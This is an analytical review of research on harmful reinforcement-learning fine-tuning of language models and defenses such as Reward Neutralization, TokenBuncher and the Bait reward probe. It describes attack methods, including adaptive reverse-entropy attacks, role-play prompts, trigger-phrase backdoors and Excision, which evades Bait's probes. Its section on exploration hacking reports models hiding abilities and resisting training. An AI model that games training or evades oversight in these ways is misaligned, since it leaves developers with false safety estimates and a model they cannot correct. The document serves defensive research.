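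The derivation in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* explains the difference. Entropy falls when training reinforces responses that are already likely and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. In useful training, the likely responses are often the good ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also attributes most of the decline in entropy to tokens with positive advantages.

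Harmful RL rewards the response that the model is unlikely to give, so entropy should rise at first. If compliance goes from 1 to 50 percent, the entropy of the choice between complying and refusing rises from 0.056 to 0.69 nats. It falls again only once most responses comply. The bound by Feng and colleagues therefore loosens as the attack begins to work.

Simple methods for keeping entropy high have a mixed record in ordinary training. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the decline in entropy but doesn't prevent it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an entropy term of fixed strength isn't enough either. These results are only mildly reassuring for defenders, because an attacker needs only enough variety in the responses to get started, whereas developers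 want to maintain it through a long run.

An attacker could also try two other remedies that practitioners use for a stalled run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) treats the loss of advantages under all-or-nothing rewards as a routine fault, and recommends supervised training first, then partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

### Reward Neutralization

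In May 2025, Cao proposed Reward Neutralization, which is meant to make refusals so uniform that a harmful reward can't rank them. Ordinary refusals often contain explanations, warnings or safer suggestions, and GRPO can reinforce these if the judge scores them above a flat refusal.

The defender also uses GRPO, with a reward that is highest for a refusal with as little information as possible. This reward penalizes explanations, technical details and elaboration, even in refusals. Cao trained the models separately for biochemical hazards and cybercrime, using 60 to 80 prompts for each. The defensive reward leveled off after about 60 to 80 steps.

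Cao then attacked the defended models with GRPO, using 20 new prompts in each domain. The table shows how harmful the models' responses were, from 0 to 10, by the same criteria that the attack rewarded.

| Attack steps | Llama 3 8B, defended | Qwen2.5-7B, defended | Ministral-8B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
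| 200 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Without the defense, all three models had scored above 7 after 200 steps, so the difference is large. But the defended Qwen model's score was still rising when the test ended. The undefended Qwen model had also been slow to change, so a longer attack might have raised the defended model's score further.

The attack still changed the defended models. Cao expects the changes to be negligible, but one printed response from a defended model after 185 steps is a garbled six-word fragment instead of a clear refusal. Such a response is harmless and gets a low score. It suggests that GRPO found some differences to reinforce, or that the training damaged the model in some other way. Cao doesn't report testing the models' ordinary abilities before or after the attack, or whether the defended models refuse safe requests.

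It is unclear how much of the protection comes from the short, uniform wording, because there is no comparison with ordinary refusal training of the same duration. Extra training that rewarded any style of refusal might have made compliance rarer.

Cao claims that the defense works against all reinforcement-learning algorithms and any reward function the attacker might choose, although the paper also says that it doesn't claim to solve every attack scenario. The experiment tested only one algorithm, GRPO, and one kind of harmful reward.

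Formally, the claim is that the expected attack reward stays low and roughly constant across harmful prompts, but this isn't enough to stop GRPO. A model that complies 1 percent of the time has an expected reward of 0.01, yet GRPO would still give each compliant response it samples a large positive advantage. The claim also extends to preference-based methods such as DPO, but these can train on harmful answers that the attacker supplies, so making the model's own responses uniform doesn't remove their training signal.

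The biggest practical problem may be how narrow the protection is. Cao expects it to cover the whole domain used in training but not other domains, so a developer would have to anticipate every domain an attacker might use. Since the effects of harmful RL usually spread across categories, an attacker might also weaken protected topics by training on an unprotected one. Cao did not test this.

### Models trained to resist

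*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studies a different problem, whether a model could influence its own training by avoiding certain responses, and shows that a model can withstand sustained RL. If the model never produces the behavior that developers want to reward, RL has nothing to reinforce.

Researchers trained models to underperform on tests of biological knowledge and programming, then used RL to try to recover the hidden ability. Some models kept underperforming. On one programming test, performance stayed low for more than 500 training steps, while a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100. Models trained less strongly to underperform generally recovered.

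Predictable mistakes were harder to train away than random ones. On a four-choice biology test, a model trained to answer incorrectly, with no fixed pattern, rose from 25 percent accuracy (chance) to over 50 percent with further training. A model whose mistakes followed a fixed pattern didn't improve, even though it followed the pattern less reliably. A model that makes random mistakes tries different answers, some of which can be correct.

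The models could resist RL without repetitive output. On another programming test, Jang and colleagues found that the trained model's responses to the same prompt shared less wording than the original model's. The trained model still resisted RL, as one would expect if variation in reward matters more than variation in text.

These models were hiding an ability, whereas a safety-aligned model refuses to use one, so the results don't directly show that a defense against harmful RL will hold. Supervised training on good examples also reversed the resistance quickly, within ten steps in the biology experiment and about 100 in a programming experiment.

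The same resistance could undermine safety work. Developers use RL to find out how dangerous a model could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before its release. If a model avoids showing a dangerous skill during that training, it will look safer than it is. A model could also resist training meant to correct its behavior. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training. They did so more often when they got that information from their environment than when it was in the prompt.

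The deliberately trained models were fairly easy to detect. A separate language model could identify them from their outputs, and adding small random changes to their parameters sometimes improved their performance, a sign of hidden ability. Jang and colleagues warn that both checks might miss stealthier models.

If a developer makes a model resistant to harmful RL, the developer's own RL-based tests could underestimate the model's worst-case abilities simply because the defense blocked the training. The developer would get a more reliable estimate by running those tests before adding the defense and also attacking the finished model with supervised training.

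## Can limiting response entropy protect a model?

TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' defense based on limiting response entropy, stopped nearly every harmful RL attack in their main tests. Low entropy explains only part of that success. When an attack also rewarded the model for being less predictable, the defense held only because of a second component, the Token Noiser, which makes an attacked model write nonsense instead of harmful answers.

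### Minimizing entropy directly

Feng and colleagues first tried a simpler method, direct entropy minimization. The model responds to a set of harmful prompts, and training adjusts the parameters to minimize

L(θ) = Σ H̄(x)

where H̄(x) is the average per-token entropy of the model's response to prompt x, and the sum runs over the defender's prompts. A safety-aligned model already gives most of its probability to refusing, so making it more certain should mostly make it more certain to refuse. The defender needs no harmful answers and no judge model.

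The table shows results for two models after a GRPO attack. The first two rows give the percentage of responses that BeaverDam-7B classified as unsafe, and the last row gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-evil, the test of specialist questions with a stated malicious purpose.

| Test after the attack | Qwen2.5-3B, no defense | Qwen2.5-3B, direct minimization | Qwen2.5-7B, no defense | Qwen2.5-7B, direct minimization |
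|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 45.8 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 40.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 75.5 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 42.5 |
| WMDP-evil | 50.0 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 56.4 |

The method lowered the StrongREJECT scores substantially, but Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score fell by less than five points. To find out why, Feng and colleagues looked at the rewards during the first ten steps of an attack on Qwen2.5-3B. Most responses earned similar low rewards, as intended, but a noticeable share earned high ones. Training had made the model nearly certain of its responses to the defender's prompts, but less certain of its responses to the attacker's. In the main experiments, both sets of prompts came from BeaverTails, so even a modest change of prompts was apparently enough to make the model less certain.

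The attacked models also kept most of their ability on WMDP-evil, so an attacker who got past the defense still had a useful model. Feng and colleagues therefore required the full method to keep entropy low on unfamiliar prompts and to damage the model if an attacker broke the defense.

### Rewarding certainty

TokenBuncher lowers entropy through reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to each harmful prompt, and the reward for a response y is

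R(x, y) = −H̄(y)

GRPO then compares the responses with one another. Suppose four responses have average entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75 nats per token. The first three are versions of a standard refusal, and the fourth starts to discuss the request. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.289, so the advantages are 0.69, 0.52, 0.52 and −1.73. Training makes the fourth response much less likely without using a judge to evaluate its content.

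Direct entropy minimization sharpens the next-token probabilities along whatever response the model has written. If that response complies, the training may concentrate more probability on complying. Reinforcement learning instead compares whole responses and suppresses those with high entropy. It keeps sampling as the model changes, so it also finds rare responses. Feng and colleagues expect this wider exploration to make low entropy carry over to new prompts.

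For harmless prompts, the reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model:

R(x, y) = −KL(π ‖ π₀)

Any change in the model's behavior on those prompts lowers the reward. Without this penalty, the model might become just as predictable when someone asks it for a story.

The entropy reward does not depend on a response's content. A model that complied with a harmful request with complete confidence would receive the highest possible reward, so TokenBuncher relies on the model already refusing such requests. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that developers finish RLHF before applying it.

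In TokenBuncher's printed examples, the original Qwen2.5-7B refuses each of four requests differently, with warnings and advice suited to the request. The defended model gives almost the same two-sentence refusal every time. Cao's Reward Neutralization aims for similar uniformity by rewarding uninformative refusals, while TokenBuncher produces it by rewarding only certainty.

### The Token Noiser

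A model with very low entropy can still be easy to redirect, because its unlikely tokens keep their order. In a softmax, the odds between two tokens a and b depend only on the difference between their logits:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(z_a − z_b)

If an attack lowers the logit of a refusal word, the relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. The most likely of these is often a word that begins a compliant answer, and it gains most of the probability that the refusal word loses.

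The Token Noiser removes this order. On harmful prompts, it adds small random amounts to the probabilities of the unlikely tokens and trains the model on the result. The following example uses an invented vocabulary of six tokens and an attack that cuts the probability of "Sorry" from 0.999 to 0.1.

| First word of the response | No noise, before | No noise, after | With noise, before | With noise, after |
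|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.99900 | 0.100 | 0.99900 | 0.100 |
| Sure | 0.00080 | 0.720 | 0.00010 | 0.090 |
| Here | 0.00015 | 0.135 | 0.00020 | 0.180 |
| lamp | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.00030 | 0.270 |
| seven | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.00015 | 0.135 |
| river | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.00025 | 0.225 |

Before the attack, both models begin with "Sorry" 99.9 percent of the time, and a user would notice no difference. After the attack, the model without noise begins a compliant answer 86 percent of the time. The model with noise does so 27 percent of the time and begins with a meaningless word 63 percent of the time.

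Errors also compound over a longer text. If a model picks a sensible token 70 percent of the time, its chance of picking 20 sensible tokens in a row is less than 0.1 percent.

Real attacks lower the probability of refusals and also raise the probability of tokens in responses that scored well, which changes the odds among the remaining tokens. The noise hinders this too, because it makes such responses rarer. In the example, the combined probability of "Sure" and "Here" falls from 0.00095 to 0.00030, so the attack has to sample about three times as many responses to find one with a compliant opening. Even then, the response can break down a few words later.

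During the first eighth of defensive training, TokenBuncher uses only the entropy and KL rewards. It then alternates between those rewards and the Token Noiser, which it applies only to harmful prompts.

### Results against four algorithms

Feng and colleagues attacked three defended models with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The table shows percentages averaged over the four algorithms, with the undefended model's result first in each pair.

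| Model | HarmBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | WMDP-evil, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.7 → 0.4 | 74.6 → 0.5 | 50.8 → 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 → 0.6 | 75.3 → 0.6 | 64.5 → 7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.6 → 0.4 | 83.7 → 1.0 | 46.5 → 8.6 |

The paper reports an average harmful score of 0.28 percent, but the 24 scores in its results average 0.60 percent. The discrepancy matters little because the highest of the 24 is only 1.92 percent.

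A second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gave broadly similar results. It rated the attacked models' responses at about 1 out of 10 on average with TokenBuncher and about 9 without it. The results were less clear for Qwen2.5-3B with TokenBuncher. Its average rating on HarmBench rose from 1.3 before the attack to as much as 2.6 afterwards, while BeaverDam-7B classified fewer than 1 percent of the responses as unsafe. Even 2.6 is lower than the original model's 4.0 without any attack.

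The WMDP-evil scores are all far below chance, so the attacked models must often have refused or failed to choose an option. The scores therefore don't measure how much the models still knew.

A model can get a low harmful score by refusing or by producing nonsense, and the printed examples include both. One response from an attacked model starts as a refusal and then turns into run-together fragments. Another is in broken Dutch, and a third is a string of characters and software version numbers. The attack clearly changed these models, but not in a way that would help an attacker.

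The attacks used the same dataset as the defense, so the near-zero scores come from conditions fairly favorable to TokenBuncher. Its results are worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### Effects on ordinary use

TokenBuncher barely reduced the models' GSM8K scores before any attack, while each of the other defenses that Feng and colleagues tested lowered them by at least 17 points.

| Benchmark (average of three models) | Original (%) | With TokenBuncher (%) |
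|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.2 | 47.7 |

The largest loss was 2.6 points, on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B. That is 13 of 500 problems, and chance could account for some of it.

Creative writing is a more obvious worry, because a defense that trains a model to be predictable might make its writing dull. Feng and colleagues used prompts based on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking and scored the responses for elaboration, flexibility, fluency and originality. They report that scores fell by an average of 0.3 percent. On the same prompts, the defended Qwen2.5-7B's responses had nearly the same entropy as the original model's, which suggests that the KL reward worked as intended.

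Customers and developers also need to be able to train a defended model further. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in two harmless ways, with supervised training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The defended model improved at about the same rate as the original in both cases.

They then checked whether this later training had weakened the defense. After harmful RL, the two models scored no higher than 0.25 percent on HarmBench and 0.64 percent on StrongREJECT. DPO on 10,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness left the defense equally strong. These were short rounds of training on narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence of how the defense would hold up over months of product development.

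### A larger model and a reasoning model

Feng and colleagues also applied TokenBuncher to Qwen2.5-14B and the R1-distilled Qwen-7B. They attacked both models only with GRPO. The figures are percentages of unsafe responses.

| Model | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.50 | 45.50 | 0.96 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with TokenBuncher | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
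| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 24.75 | 46.00 | 37.38 | 69.97 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B with TokenBuncher | 12.50 | 11.50 | 12.14 | 12.46 |

The larger model behaved like the others. The reasoning model gave unsafe responses to about 12 percent of the prompts, but the attack did not cause this, because the defended model had given about as many before the attack. TokenBuncher had cut the model's original harmfulness by half on HarmBench and by two thirds on StrongREJECT, and it kept harmfulness from rising during the attack.

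The remaining 12 percent probably arises because the reward does not depend on the content of the response. The R1-distilled model had weak safeguards to begin with. Where it already answered a harmful request with confidence, rewarding certainty did not train it to refuse. A developer could test this explanation by giving such a model proper refusal training before applying TokenBuncher.

The defense did not reduce the reasoning model's mathematics scores. GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.0 to 75.8 percent and MATH accuracy from 81.4 to 82.8 percent. These are encouraging results for one small reasoning model under one standard attack.

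### Which part does the work

To separate the effects of low entropy and noise, Feng and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Token Noiser. They used the standard GRPO attack and an adaptive attack they call reverse entropy, which rewards uncertain responses as well as harmful ones. The table gives percentages after each attack.

| Defense | Attack | HarmBench, unsafe | StrongREJECT, unsafe | GSM8K, correct | WMDP-evil, correct |
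|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenBuncher without the Token Noiser | Standard | 1.25 | 2.24 | 89.0 | 46.7 |
| Full TokenBuncher | Standard | 0.75 | 0.32 | 68.8 | 8.0 |
| TokenBuncher without the Token Noiser | Reverse entropy | 44.75 | 71.88 | 87.8 | 39.2 |
| Full TokenBuncher | Reverse entropy | 0.20 | 1.60 | 58.4 | 6.6 |

The entropy reward was enough to protect the model against the standard attack on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Direct minimization also lowers entropy, but it left a HarmBench score of 40.5 percent, compared with 1.25 percent for the entropy reward. Most of this difference came from using reinforcement learning to lower entropy, as Feng and colleagues had expected.

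Low entropy alone did not protect the model on WMDP-evil, where it still answered 47 percent of the questions correctly. The defender's everyday harmful requests may have differed too much from these specialist multiple-choice questions for the low entropy to carry over. With the Token Noiser, accuracy fell to 8 percent.

The reverse-entropy attack is the most important test, because it shows what happens when an attacker knows how the defense works. Without the Token Noiser, it made Qwen2.5-7B about as harmful as an undefended model and left its mathematics intact. With the Token Noiser, it raised the HarmBench score to only 0.20 percent. (One unsafe response in 400 would be 0.25 percent, so the published figure probably contains a small error.)

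The theorem behind the defense bounds the gradient by the square root of the entropy. This bound holds for any reward of limited size, including a reward for entropy, yet the attack succeeded against a low-entropy model. One likely reason is that GRPO magnifies even tiny differences in reward, and differences in entropy, unlike noise in a judge's scores, all push the model toward more varied responses. Once the responses vary enough to differ in harmfulness, the reward for harmful answers can train the model.

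The noise reduces the model's math accuracy only when someone attacks it. Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.6 percent of the GSM8K problems after the defense, 68.8 percent after the standard attack and 58.4 percent after the reverse-entropy attack. MATH accuracy fell from 72.8 percent to 54.2 and 42.8 percent, respectively. Feng and colleagues intend this loss as a deterrent, but the attacked model can still solve most grade-school problems. Its failure on harmful questions is the more useful protection.

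The attacked models also lost ability because training was still changing them. Without the Token Noiser, the standard attack barely changed the models' refusals or mathematical ability, which is consistent with training having stalled. With it, training continued but left the models useless. Whether further training could repair these models is an open question.

### Other adaptive attacks

Feng and colleagues tried to bypass the defense on Qwen2.5-7B in several other ways. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses after each attack. For attacks they tried with several settings, it shows the highest percentage on each benchmark.

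| Change to the attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| More random sampling | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| Larger groups, same total number of responses | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Five times as many training steps | 1.25 | 1.92 |
| New prompts in plain wording | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| New prompts with slang, dialect and misspellings | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| New prompts with role-play and invented scenarios | 13.50 | 14.06 |
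| The same role-play prompts, after further defensive training | 0.50 | 0.00 |

More random sampling increased harmfulness slightly, up to the point where the responses began to contain random characters.

The test of larger groups is weaker than it looks. Memory limits forced Feng and colleagues to use fewer prompts per step as the groups grew, so the attack sampled no more responses in total. When compliance is rare, the total number of responses is what matters. They correctly describe the result as applying under a fixed memory budget.

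The longer attack is more informative, because it sampled about five times as many responses. At the rate of the standard attack, it would have taken about eight GPU-hours. The harmful scores barely changed, and Llama-3.1-70B rated the responses at almost zero, lower than after the shorter attack. More training seems to have made the model's responses more nonsensical. Eight GPU-hours would still cost a tiny fraction of the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed a determined attacker could spend.

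Role-play prompts exposed the clearest weakness, raising the HarmBench score to 13.5 percent. That is well below the 45 percent of an undefended model after the standard attack, but above the original Qwen2.5-7B's 7.75 percent. The failure looks worse in the ratings of the second judge, Llama-3.1-70B, which gave the HarmBench responses an average of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 0.6 for the defended model after the standard attack and 4.2 for the original model.

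Feng and colleagues then added a tenth of the role-play data to the defender's prompts and trained the model for another 100 steps. The same attack now reached only 0.5 percent. A developer can therefore close a gap it knows about, but the defense might still fail against the next unfamiliar style, which may appear too late to fix an open-weight model. Feng and colleagues argue, reasonably, that large developers have the resources to collect broader data, but an attacker needs only one style the developer missed.

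Two further attacks disguised the harmful training. In one, 90 percent of the data was ordinary mathematics problems. In the other, the reward favored harmful answers only when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase, so that the trained model would seem safe to anyone who didn't know the phrase. Neither produced a harmful score above 0.64 percent. The first attack resembles what might happen when a customer trains on mostly legitimate data, but Feng and colleagues did not report how good the model was at mathematics afterwards. If the harmful 10 percent sets off the Token Noiser, an honest customer with some bad data could end up with a damaged model.

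Most of these attacks have no matching result for an undefended model. Some may be weak in themselves, in which case a low score overstates TokenBuncher's protection. The main exception is the reverse-entropy attack, which is known to work when the Token Noiser is missing.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

A short round of supervised training before harmful RL is a natural way to get around TokenBuncher, because it can create the response variety that the RL depends on.

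To prepare for this, Feng and colleagues combined their method with a modified version of SEAM, a defense that aims to make a model lose general ability as supervised training makes it more harmful. They then attacked the defended model with harmful SFT followed by harmful RL. The model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell further as the attack included more supervised training. Once the model was about as harmful as an undefended model after harmful RL, it had lost much of that accuracy.

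This attack does make the model harmful, and the protection depends on the model losing ability in the process. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that current defenses against supervised attacks are imperfect. How much ability the model loses may also depend on how well the attacker chooses the training answers and settings, both of which made a large difference in the comparisons of harmful SFT and harmful RL.

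SEAM is not very reliable to build on either. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple variations of fine-tuning attacks bypassed SEAM and TAR, and their own training-free attacks worked against both. The training-free attacks are a separate problem for TokenBuncher because editing a model's parameters to suppress refusal involves no sampling or rewards, so low entropy gives no obvious protection against it.

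### No independent test so far

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the team appears to have published a replication of these results or an attack on TokenBuncher. Huang and colleagues discuss TokenBuncher, but their main experiments compare their own defense only with no defense.

Before stress-testing the Booster defense, Hossain and colleagues checked their copy of it with a simple supervised attack on Llama-2-7B. Booster passed, with a StrongREJECT score of 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the undefended model. But when they searched for the most damaging attack settings on newer models, Booster gave almost no protection.

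Feng and colleagues tested their defense against more kinds of attack than many such papers do, but they warn that it is a first attempt and that better attacks may defeat it. A similar stress test would let the attacker tune each attack against the defended model, use far more computing power and choose prompts the defender has never seen. It would also need to include larger reasoning models, because the adaptive attacks in the table used only Qwen2.5-7B and no experiment used a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

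## What can a company that sells reinforcement-learning training do?

A company that runs the training can intervene at any point in a customer's job, whereas a publisher of open weights has to build in every safeguard before release. The training company can reject the prompts, test the reward function, change the updates or withhold the finished model.

This control matters most for closed models such as OpenAI's o4-mini or Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, because outsiders can train them only through a service. Anyone with suitable hardware can attack an open model such as GPT-OSS-20B without a provider. Even for open models, a service that blocks the attack still stops people who lack the hardware or skill to run reinforcement learning themselves.

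### The attack on Tinker

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues reported carrying out harmful RL through Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service. They said it cost as little as $20, giving a model called Inkling as their example, but their published scores are for GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful score is the average rating from a judge model, Qwen3-8B, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Harmful score before | Harmful score after |
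|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

They also connected the trained model to software tools and had it generate part of an exploit automatically. They deleted the model after the experiments.

The training ran to completion, so any screening Tinker had did not stop it. An ordinary content filter would probably have recognized the prompts, which came from a public collection of harmful requests.

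### Probing the reward function

Huang and colleagues propose a defense called Bait for jobs in which the provider can't see how the customer's software calculates rewards. Bait tests the reward function by giving it responses the provider already knows to be harmful.

The provider first uses harmful RL to make an unrestricted model, the Bait model. During a customer's job, it replaces some of the responses in a group with the Bait model's responses to the same prompt and doesn't reveal which ones they are. (A coin flip decides whether a group gets these probes at all, so some groups go unchecked.) When the rewards come back, the provider calculates the reward divergence:

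δ = mean reward of the probes − mean reward of the model's own responses

If δ is zero or positive, meaning the harmful responses scored at least as well as the model's own, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group. It then calculates advantages and updates the model as usual, using only the model's own responses.

Suppose a group has two probes and six of the model's own responses, and the customer's reward function rates compliance from 0 to 10. The probes score 9 and 8, for a mean of 8.5. The model's own responses score 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, for a mean of 1. The divergence is 7.5, so the provider reverses the rewards.

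| The model's own responses | Reward | Advantage without Bait | Advantage with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flat refusals | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two refusals with general tips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One partly compliant answer | 4 | 2.12 | −2.12 |

The update would otherwise have reinforced the partly compliant answer, but Bait makes that answer less likely and the flat refusals more likely.

The method can also distinguish an attack from legitimate safety training on the same prompts. A customer who is teaching a model to refuse gives the probes low scores, so δ is negative and the method leaves the rewards unchanged.

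Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how often Bait misses a harmful reward function. If rewards lie between 0 and C, and the expected divergence under a harmful reward function is β, the probability of missing a group is at most

2 exp(−nβ² / 2C²)

where n is the number of probes or the number of the model's own responses, whichever is smaller. Their standard setup has six probes in a group of 24, so n is 6. Even if every probe earned the maximum reward and every other response earned zero, the bound would be 10 percent. With an expected divergence of 7 on a ten-point scale, it is 46 percent. In the experiments, the provider missed fewer than 10 percent of groups throughout training, so the measurements are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

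The divergence also depends on the model still refusing. If the model already complies as fully as the Bait model does, both kinds of response earn similar rewards and δ can easily be negative. An attacker who starts with a partly unaligned model would therefore be harder to detect.

### False alarms on honest jobs

The provider applies the same test to ordinary tasks and can wrongly conclude that their reward functions are harmful. Early in training on one such task, it did so in as many as 75 percent of groups.

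Most of these false alarms had no effect. Early in training, the model almost never solved the task, so all its own responses in a group usually earned zero. The probes' average can't be lower than that, so δ was zero or positive, which triggered the alarm. But reversing the sign of a zero reward changes nothing, and when all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero anyway. As the model learned to solve the task, its own average rose above the probes' average and false alarms became rarer.

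The danger is greater when some of the model's responses are correct. If one of 18 responses and one of six probes solve the task, the probes have the higher average. Reversing the rewards then penalizes the model's only correct response.

This could happen often on tasks that the model can already partly do. Harmful RL usually leaves most abilities intact, so a Bait model made from the customer's starting model might solve the task about as often as the customer's model does at first. If both solved it half the time, six probes would score at least as well as 18 ordinary responses in about 55 percent of groups. Training would then reward wrong answers about as often as right ones. If the customer's model fell behind the Bait model, false alarms would become more frequent and make the customer's model even worse.

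Real customers are likely to be in this position. Amazon Web Services' *Preparing data for RFT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for models with moderate initial performance, and supervised training first for models that earn no reward. Huang and colleagues examined false alarms on a task where accuracy began near zero, so their test doesn't show how Bait would affect customers who follow this advice.

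A provider could avoid many of these false alarms by inserting probes only when a content filter flags the prompt as harmful. It could also combine the results from many groups before acting. Huang and colleagues did not test either change.

### Results on three tasks

Huang and colleagues tested Bait on their own training system because Tinker customers can't change the parts of the process that the defense has to modify. In the main experiments, a fifth of the prompts were harmful and the rest came from one of three ordinary tasks: an arithmetic game with playing cards (EZPoints), household tasks in a simulated home (AlfWorld), or shopping on a simulated website (WebShop). The table gives each result's average and variation over three runs.

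| Task | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, Bait | Task accuracy (%), no defense | Task accuracy (%), Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 91.9 ± 4.5 | 95.7 ± 2.0 |
| AlfWorld | 59.4 ± 5.4 | 14.5 ± 11.5 | 50.1 ± 4.0 | 49.1 ± 7.9 |
| WebShop | 61.1 ± 1.4 | 22.0 ± 14.0 | 62.0 ± 3.8 | 61.1 ± 5.7 |

On EZPoints, Bait kept the harmful score almost at its level before training, 6.75. The results for AlfWorld and WebShop were much less consistent. The harmful score on WebShop averaged 22 with a variation of 14, so at least one run probably ended well above 30. A provider needs protection on every job, so the average makes Bait look more dependable than it was. The model's accuracy on the ordinary tasks hardly changed.

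The defense also worked when the attack used harmful prompts from two datasets that the Bait model had not trained on, with final harmful scores of 6.6 and 6.8. On HarmBench, the score after an attack was 31.9 without Bait and 8.6 with it.

All the models in these tests were small, and the attack had little effect on the larger ones. Without a defense, the harmful score reached 37.1 for a Qwen3 model with 2 billion parameters but only 11.2 for one with 8 billion. Bait lowered these scores to 9.5 and 7.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust, but their attack on the even larger GPT-OSS-20B was far more successful. The mixed training may have been too mild to change the 8-billion-parameter model much, in which case that model's result is a weak test of the defense.

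The same judge model, Qwen3-8B, was used to compute the attack's rewards and to measure its success. Some of the high scores when no defense was used could therefore come from answers that this judge scores highly but that would be of little use to an attacker.

Bait increased training time by 3.8 percent, mostly because of the extra responses. It increased memory use by 46.7 percent because the Bait model stays loaded during the job, though a provider running many jobs could probably share one Bait model among them. The customer also loses some training material, since the probes replace a quarter of the responses in each group where the provider inserts them.

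### An attacker who knows about the probes

A customer who knows about Bait can try to give the probes low rewards. Huang and colleagues tested one such strategy, Excision, in which the attacker assumes the highest-scoring responses are probes and sets their rewards to zero.

At its most effective, Excision raised the share of missed groups from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. It did not make the model more harmful than the ordinary attack did. With six probes per group, the final harmful score was 6.2 for Excision and 6.9 for the ordinary attack.

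Excision fails partly because it also removes the rewards for the model's own most harmful responses, which the attacker wants to reinforce. Even without Bait, Excision lowered the attack's final score from 28.6 to 18.9. Zeroing the rewards for more responses doesn't help, because it lowers the average for the model's own responses as well as for the probes.

The number of probes matters more against an informed attacker. With only one probe in each group, the harmful score was 6.1 after the ordinary attack but 13.7 after Excision.

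Huang and colleagues argue that attackers can't reliably tell the probes from the model's own responses. Excision tests this only for an attacker who relies on the rewards. The probes come from a different model, so differences besides reward might reveal them. Huang and colleagues leave other strategies to future work. Their theorem offers little reassurance here, because its bound on missed groups weakens as the attacker gets better at identifying probes.

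A provider could make evasion harder by judging the whole job instead of each group separately. If an attacker got 30 percent of harmful groups past the test, the provider would still detect the other 70 percent. Over 100 independent groups, the chance of detecting fewer than half is less than 1 in 10,000. The provider could then stop the job and investigate. Stopping the job would also be better for honest customers whose reward function has gone wrong than silently training their model in the opposite direction.

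### The risk of keeping a harmful model

To use Bait, a provider has to make and store a model that answers harmful requests. An employee or intruder could steal it, and it has to run on the same infrastructure that serves customers.

The defense may keep an attacker from getting a harmful model but still supply harmful answers throughout the job. The customer's reward function has to read the responses to score them, so an attacker who submits harmful prompts receives the Bait model's answers. The attacker could save these answers and use them directly or as data for harmful SFT on an open-weight model.

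How serious this is depends on the Bait model. A small model with little specialist knowledge would reveal less, but its answers might be easier to distinguish from those of the customer's model. A provider could also train the Bait model to write answers that sound compliant but contain no usable instructions. Judge models often give such answers high scores, so the answers might still work as probes. The provider would have to check that they were useless and that an attacker's reward function scored them higher than refusals.

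The provider could also limit the number of probes and stop a job soon after detecting a harmful reward function. This would expose far fewer answers than continuing to correct the training until the job ends.

### What providers say they check

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of a safety check for reinforcement fine-tuning, but it is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start them from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and the company had scheduled that model for shutdown on October 23, 2026. If the shutdown happened on schedule, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning has effectively ended.

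Under its published procedure, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many responses in any category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. When a customer pauses a job, OpenAI screens the saved version for safety before anyone can use it.

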